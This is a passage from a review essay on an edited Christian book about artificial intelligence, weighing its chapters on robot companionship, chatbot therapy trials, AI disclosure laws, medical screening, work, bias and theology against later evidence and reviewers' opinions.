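Later results are less encouraging. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review that found modest reductions in depression, but the trials were too weak to show whether the technology was responsible. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers over a year.

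Wyatt would let machines help with diagnosis and treatment planning, and leave empathy to people. But Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes researchers who scored a chatbot on the scale used for human therapists. The chatbot displayed remarkable empathy but was poor at adapting its techniques to the individual. Wyatt would say that displaying empathy isn't the same as having it, and his argument would hold even if the display were perfect. Still, the result suggests that machines needn't sound cold.

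Researchers have also run trials of chatbots as companions. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks, varying whether the chatbot used text or voice and whether the conversations were personal. These conditions made no significant difference to loneliness or the other outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already lonely or struggling. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether having one is better than having none.

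*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) suggests that a chatbot's company can relieve loneliness, at least for an hour or so. In its week-long experiment, loneliness scores averaged about 37 before a session and nearly 8 points lower afterwards. Loneliness also declined over the week among people who had no chatbot and only answered the daily questions. The researchers suggest that participants may have experienced the repeated check-ins as caring. If they are right, people can take comfort from something that doesn't care about them, even a questionnaire.

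Chatbots may do less for lasting loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did and expressed more empathy than the human partners, but reduced loneliness no more than the journal. Students were more likely to return a human partner's sympathy than Sam's. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, thinks Sam may not have eased loneliness because people who talk to a chatbot never have the chance to give anything back.

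The comparison was not perfectly fair. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. The students also had plenty of other company, and the senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, suggests that chatbots might do more for isolated old people. The study is still the best evidence in Wyatt's favour. Li's explanation is close to aprayer attributed to St Francis that Wyatt quotes in his paper, "not so much seek to be consoled as to console". The result also supports Wyatt's claim about the supply of carers, because untrained eighteen-year-olds with phones relieved loneliness.

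It also makes Miriam's afternoon with Paro look less simple, because she was doing the consoling. The chatbot trials don't test whether consoling helps the person who gives it when the recipient can't benefit. Moyle and colleagues (2017) came close to testing this in a trial with 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. They compared Paro with usual care and with the same seal with its robotics switched off. Paro improved mood and agitation more than usual care on some measures, but it beat the switched-off seal only in keeping people engaged. Much of the benefit may come from having something soft to hold, which few people would see as a threat to human relationships.

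The evidence over longer periods is observational. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that Dunn and Dunigan Folk surveyed 2,000 adults four times over a year and linked increased chatbot use to loneliness. That fits Wyatt's fear that AI companions will displace friends, though people also turn to chatbots when they already have few friends.

### Wyatt in 2024

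In the later London lecture, Wyatt summarised a Cardiff University study of Replika users on Reddit, who said that the app made them feel less alone and was always there. Some found it boring because it agreed with everything, and some called it addictive. He also cited a study of 1,000 students who used Replika, 30 of whom volunteered that it had stopped them from killing themselves. These are self-reports, and he contrasted them with cases in which chatbots appear to have encouraged vulnerable people to end their lives.

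His theological criticism was harsher than before. He called an ever-present comforter that knows us better than we know ourselves a "technological parody of the Holy Spirit". But his practical advice had become more accommodating. He accepted therapeutic uses of AI for people with mental health problems or autism, but opposed using it to replace normal relationships. For people who use AI companions anyway, he recommended reducing the harm, as doctors do when they give clean needles to drug addicts.

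The evidence supports this position better than it supports a blanket rejection, but treatment is hard to separate from companionship. Therabot was a treatment, yet its users came to "almost treat the software like a friend", which Jacobson had not expected. Therapy depends partly on the patient's trust in the therapist, so a good therapy chatbot will encourage the attachment that Wyatt wants to prevent.

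### Telling people that it is a machine

Wyatt's paper also tentatively favours a legal remedy. In 2015 the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a "Turing Red Flag" law that would require designers to prevent people from mistaking an autonomous system for one that a human controls. Wyatt suggests that a chatbot might have to remind users in every interaction that they are talking to a simulation.

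Lawmakers have since adopted milder versions. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to state clearly that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Operators must always tell users they know to be minors that the chatbot is artificial, and remind them at least every three hours during continuous use. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which the Act scheduled for August 2026, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

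These rules are worth having because they protect people from being fooled, but most of Wyatt's examples involve people who were not fooled. One Replika user told the Cardiff researchers that the chatbot made them happy even though they knew, at the back of their mind, that it was only an app. Wyatt himself says that anthropomorphism happens quickly and without conscious control, so a label won't stop it. George raises the more demanding idea that designers could make systems easy to use but obviously not human. A rule against chatbots claiming to be lonely would partly achieve this, and would address the manipulation Wyatt described in 2024 more directly than a red flag.

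### Sex, art, work and data

Andrew Graystone's chapter applies the argument about simulation to sex. According to the NetGalley reader, he argues that a sex robot offers orgasm without connection or context, far from the Christian vision of intimacy, and that later generations may stop distinguishing the virtual from the real. George, who notes Graystone's phrase "the sacrament of touch", replies that sexual technology need not imitate a person and could be something a couple use together. Graystone's objection is much weaker against that kind of technology. The "good enough" argument is also made for sex robots, on behalf of prisoners, soldiers and disabled people who have no partner. Wyatt rejects it in his 2019 paper and expects that criminal sanctions will be necessary, partly because acting out violence on a humanlike robot might harm the user, though he offers no evidence that it does.

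Andrzej Turkanik treats art as a vocation and holds that much great art comes only from people who have known suffering. Like Wyatt on compassion, he thinks a thing's value depends partly on where it came from. AI can already produce new and valuable work in mathematics, so suffering is a better way to distinguish artists from machines than novelty alone. It explains why a mourner might care who wrote a lament, but much less about the value of a pleasing wallpaper pattern, since nobody needs to have suffered to design one.

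Cameron's chapter on employment, "Are the Robots coming for our jobs?", is more cautious than its title suggests. He claims only that there is a real possibility that technology will destroy jobs faster than it creates them, and that we should prepare for it as people insure their houses against fire. His best evidence is historical. In the first six decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution, output per worker rose by 46% while real wages rose by 14%, and because working hours grew by 20%, hourly pay fell. The machines made later generations rich, but that did not help the weavers of the time. His comparison of Kodak, which once employed 145,000 people, with Instagram, which had 13 when Facebook bought it, is weaker because Kodak employed people to make film and cameras, while the people who now make phones work for companies other than Instagram.

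He is less interested in lost income than in what people would do all day. He wants a theology of retirement and leisure, and thinks churches, which already depend on volunteers, should prepare for many more of them. A student at one of his lectures asked whether graduates would have to retire as soon as they left college. His remedy is weak here, because if employers cut jobs by not hiring, a theology of retirement would be little use to someone who has never had a job.

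Nathan Mladin, a researcher at the religion think tank Theos according to Premier Unbelievable, wrote the chapter on surveillance capitalism with Williams. They compare an all-knowing, all-loving God with technology companies that also seem to know everything but treat people as data, and they recommend contentment and patience in place of consumption and instant gratification. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, Zuboff complains about secrecy, because the companies watch from behind a one-way mirror and nobody can object. In Christian belief, God's knowledge of people is also one-sided and they can't opt out of it, but God's love makes it tolerable. A company that disclosed everything it collected would satisfy much of Zuboff's complaint but still lack the love that Mladin and Williams attribute to God. Replika is advertised as offering both knowledge and love, as a companion that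 is always listening and "who cares".

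## What did reviewers say, and were they right?

Reviewers mostly liked the book, but they disagreed about which parts were most worth reading. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, wrote in the *Church Times* in September 2021 that it was "best read backwards", because the chapters on sex, work, health and data in Part 3 were the most valuable. Croft sat on the House of Lords Select Committee on AI and was a founding board member of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body. When he first looked into AI, conscious machines kept him awake at night, but soon it was "unregulated narrow AI" instead, meaning systems already in use that apply huge amounts of data to a limited task. He found Parts 1 and 2 a good introduction, but "a bit speculative and arm's-length".

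David Owen, who teaches computer science at Messiah University, a Christian university in Pennsylvania, most valued the book's ideas about what it means to be human. Owen summed them up by quoting Wyatt's first chapter, from the part of the book that Croft found speculative. Wyatt suggests that machine intelligence has become a "distorting lens" through which people see their own humanity, and that Christians now have an unusual opportunity to understand that humanity better.

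Croft's preference made sense in 2021, but the practical chapters depend on the theoretical ones. Nobody can explain what is wrong with a robot's sympathy without some idea of what a person is. The theoretical questions were also less remote than he thought. Jennifer George, who reviewed the book in March 2022, recalled that her two-year-old son had been upset several times because Alexa did not understand him. She pointed out that nobody yet knows how such conversations affect children as they grow up.

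### Medicine and work

Croft was surprised that Wyatt's chapter on health and social care wasn't more positive about AI's "immense potential for good" in diagnosing and treating life-threatening diseases. Wyatt accepted this use in his 2019 paper and isn't hostile to it. In a 2023 Goodreads review, Brian Fisher calls AI's assessment of diagnostic images "very impressive" while discussing the chapter, but it's unclear whether this is Wyatt's opinion or his own. Croft and Wyatt disagree about emphasis, and a large trial has since strengthened Croft's case.

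*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. With AI, a program scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then two radiologists read the highest-scoring scans and one read the rest. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results do not show whether AI saved lives. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer.

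George credits the book with raising the question of whether probability is a good enough basis for decisions in medicine. But radiologists also rely on probabilities, and without AI they missed about a quarter of the cancers in the trial. For this task, it is more useful to ask which method misses fewer cancers without causing more false alarms.

Croft also hoped that AI would raise standards of care in the majority world, the poorer countries where most people live. A Swedish trial can't test that. Saving radiologists' time could matter more where there are few of them, but the program would be little help to a woman without access to a scanner or to treatment afterwards.

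Fisher worries that AI could end face-to-face meetings between doctors and patients, but radiologists who read screening scans seldom meet the women concerned. Hospitals could even choose to spend the time saved with patients. A more enthusiastic account of AI diagnosis would therefore have helped Wyatt's case for human care.

Croft was also surprised that Cameron's chapter on employment had so little about the gig economy, in which people find short jobs through an app, and about "what happens when humans work for machines". Fisher reports that Cameron quotes Vint Cerf, who sees no reason to think technology will stop creating more jobs than it destroys, and answers him with the political scientist Charles Murray, who thinks this time is different. Their dispute is about the number of jobs and doesn't cover couriers who have work but are managed by software that assigns their deliveries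 and sets their pay. Cameron's theology of leisure wouldn't help them either, so Croft is right that the chapter leaves out a large part of its subject.

### Bias and machines that learn

Croft wanted the whole book to say more about bias and transparency in decisions made by algorithms. A program that learns from past decisions about loans or jobs can repeat their unfairness, and the people it turns down may never find out why. Fisher complains that Williams's history of AI neglects artificial neural networks, programs that loosely imitate networks of brain cells and learn from examples. He argues that explaining how people train them would have shown readers how limited data can produce bias.

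Brian Monahan, a retired computer scientist, saw the lack of technical detail as a strength. His review in *Science and Christian Belief*, reprinted in *Faith and Thought*, praised the book's "technology-agnostic approach", which requires no knowledge of particular systems, and noted that the book came out well before ChatGPT. This approach has kept the book from dating quickly. But learning from data is a lasting part of AI, and a reader who doesn't know about it will find it hard to understand where bias comes from.

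Monahan himself is wrong on this point. He writes that training determines how modern AIs behave, and then that an AI given any goal "pursues it relentlessly, whatever it is". Companies train chatbots to refuse some requests, and the chatbots often do. So training can affect which goals a chatbot will pursue, even though it doesn't give the chatbot a conscience.

The book does discuss some unfair uses of data. Rogers quotes a passage about a Chinese system that scores citizens and companies for trustworthiness, so that the state can deny dissidents and their families jobs, housing and banking. Officials intend that harm, but a biased lending program can harm people without anyone wanting it to, which makes the harm harder to detect and makes it harder to decide who is responsible.

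Wyatt comes closer to the problem when he criticises the Silicon Valley values in these machines, which the NetGalley reader summarises as male, young, white and single. His concern is fair, but a more varied team of programmers could still train a system on unfair records. Croft and Fisher have found a real gap, which is more serious than the book's omission of the gig economy because it affects medicine, employment and surveillance.

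### Is the book too Western?

George, who was born and raised in Sri Lanka, heads the computing department at Goldsmiths, University of London. She specialises in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines, and in accessibility for disabled users. She objected to Williams describing a challenge to belief in human embodiment as the most familiar one "in the West". She found this mildly offensive because it seemed to leave out Jews and Christians elsewhere, though she wasn't sure he meant it that way. She also disliked a reference to "Western Technology", which ignores advances made elsewhere, and called for the decolonisation of research.

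A more charitable reading is that Williams added "in the West" to limit his claim to the part of the world he knows. Without those words, his sentence would have implied that everyone faces the same challenge. The phrase "Western Technology" is harder to defend, because so much of the world's robotics comes from Japan, South Korea and China.

Ramachandra's chapter on Asia shows that the book looks beyond the West, and George found his discussion of how people humanise robots thought-provoking. But the chapter doesn't fully answer her complaint, because his best examples come from Shinto and Buddhist culture in Japan and Korea, and she was asking about Bible believers outside the West. A Christian in Colombo or Lagos may worry less about whether a robot could be a person than about who owns the technology and who can afford it. Croft's remark about health care in the majority world points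 to the same weakness, although he does not call it a Western bias. One chapter on Asia out of fourteen is also a small share, since most Christians now live in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### Is the theology thin?

Several online reviewers thought so. The NetGalley reader called the theology "pretty light" and found many of the essays too broad, too academic or too repetitive. Fisher found Part 2 lightweight, and another Goodreads reviewer, Micah Natal, called the book an introduction to AI "with a light dusting of faith".

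Mary Mc Vicker (2023), by contrast, in *AI and all that*, a review for the newspaper *Evangelicals Now*, found the Christian hope of a new heaven and a new earth running through the whole book. She thought this could strengthen readers' faith at a time when many people fear the future. She had admired Wyatt's clear explanations at a seminar, and she found the book gripping, though books about technology often daunted her. Her review and the critics' can both be accurate, because she was looking for encouragement and a book she could follow, while they were looking for more doctrine.

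Monahan approved of the book's neutrality between churches and thought that even secular readers might find it useful. But that neutrality is also a weakness, because churches disagree about matters that bear on AI, such as what the image of God is. The theology is also too brief, though it isn't light. Song's chapter, which the Goodreads reviewer Nathan Marone found the most challenging in the book, makes a serious theological argument, but its 14 pages leave little room for objections such as the possibility that God could give a machine a calling.

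Fisher's criticism is unfair in one respect. He says the book seems to ignore the huge issues raised by transhumanism, but he does not mention Lorrimar's chapter, which deals with them.

George wanted more on how Christian ethics differs from secular ethics. She asked whether anyone could ever compute a definition of sin for an AI if developers everywhere use a secular standard. Programmers could give a machine a list of forbidden acts, but sin is harder to specify because Christians understand it as a wrong against God, which can lie in a motive as well as an act. The difference would often have no practical effect, since Christian and secular ethics both condemn fraud and cruelty.

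The difference matters more in Graystone's chapter on sex. Someone who judges actions only by consent and harm may see nothing wrong with using a sex robot in private, whereas a Christian may think it misuses something God made for marriage. Fisher complains that Graystone never mentions celibacy and seems to ignore morality. The complaint about morality goes too far, because Graystone does contrast sex robots with a Christian vision of intimacy. But if he leaves out celibacy, he misses a good reply to the claim that people without partners need such machines, since Christians have long held that a life without sex can be full.

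### Engineers as "them"

Owen noticed an "us and them" tone in several chapters, where "us" meant Christians who do not develop new technology and "them" meant the people, or perhaps future robots, who do. He said that Robinson mentions computing professionals in the introduction only to remind them of their ethical responsibilities, and he wondered whether Christian engineers would be more receptive if the book did more to affirm the creative, cooperative work behind AI. Owen thanked God for a job he enjoys, and thought that good software can honour God through its elegant design as well as its uses. He recommended the book and did not want readers to take his concern as criticism.

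The criticism is still reasonable. Wyatt's remark about Silicon Valley fits the pattern, even if it is fair. But Robinson builds machines himself, and Rogers quotes a passage arguing that people reflect God by creating things, so Christians can't take a "totally negative view of technology". The book's theology therefore honours engineers, but the book says less about their daily work, even though they are the readers best placed to act on its advice.

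George offers those engineers something more practical. She adapts a framework that the design researcher Gilbert Cockton published in 2010, and which she used in her own doctoral research, to suggest four sets of questions for anyone designing a robot:

1. Beneficiaries: does the robot meet a real need or improve its users' experience, or does it only make money for an investor?
2. Evaluation: who will judge the robot, how will ethics enter into it, and will anyone look at the long-term effects?
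3. Artefact: what exactly is the product or service?
4. Purpose: what is it for, and how does that compare with what the beneficiaries need?

Designers can ask these questions before a product exists. This is an advantage over the Amish criteria in Herzfeld's chapter, which a community applies to a device that already exists. But the framework has no rule for cases where a robot benefits its investors and harms its users, so designers would still need an ethical theory or a law to settle them.

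The question about long-term effects is the most useful. George observes that the ethical review of a study covers any immediate harm to the participants. A chatbot therapist could pass that review while slowly changing what people expect from therapy, and a trial lasting a few weeks would not detect the change.

### Readers and influence

The book had a respectable reception among Christians. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, wrote the foreword. Campbell (2021), reviewing it for *Premier Christianity*, found "an array of insights from experts in a range of fields". Calvin University's faith and technology hub lists it. Rogers, a former president of Cornerstone, a Christian university in Michigan, still thought it worth reading in 2025. Its general readership looks small, with 24 ratings on Goodreads by 2026, 16 of them four or five stars.

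All the newspaper, magazine and journal reviews discussed here appeared in Christian publications, so they can't show whether Monahan was right about secular readers. However, Ben Jeapes, another Goodreads reviewer, agreed that the book would be useful even without the theology.

There is little evidence that the book influenced later scholarship. In his paper on Descartes for *Faith and Thought*, Williams cites Song's chapter, but he co-edited the book, so his citation is weak evidence that it influenced anyone else.
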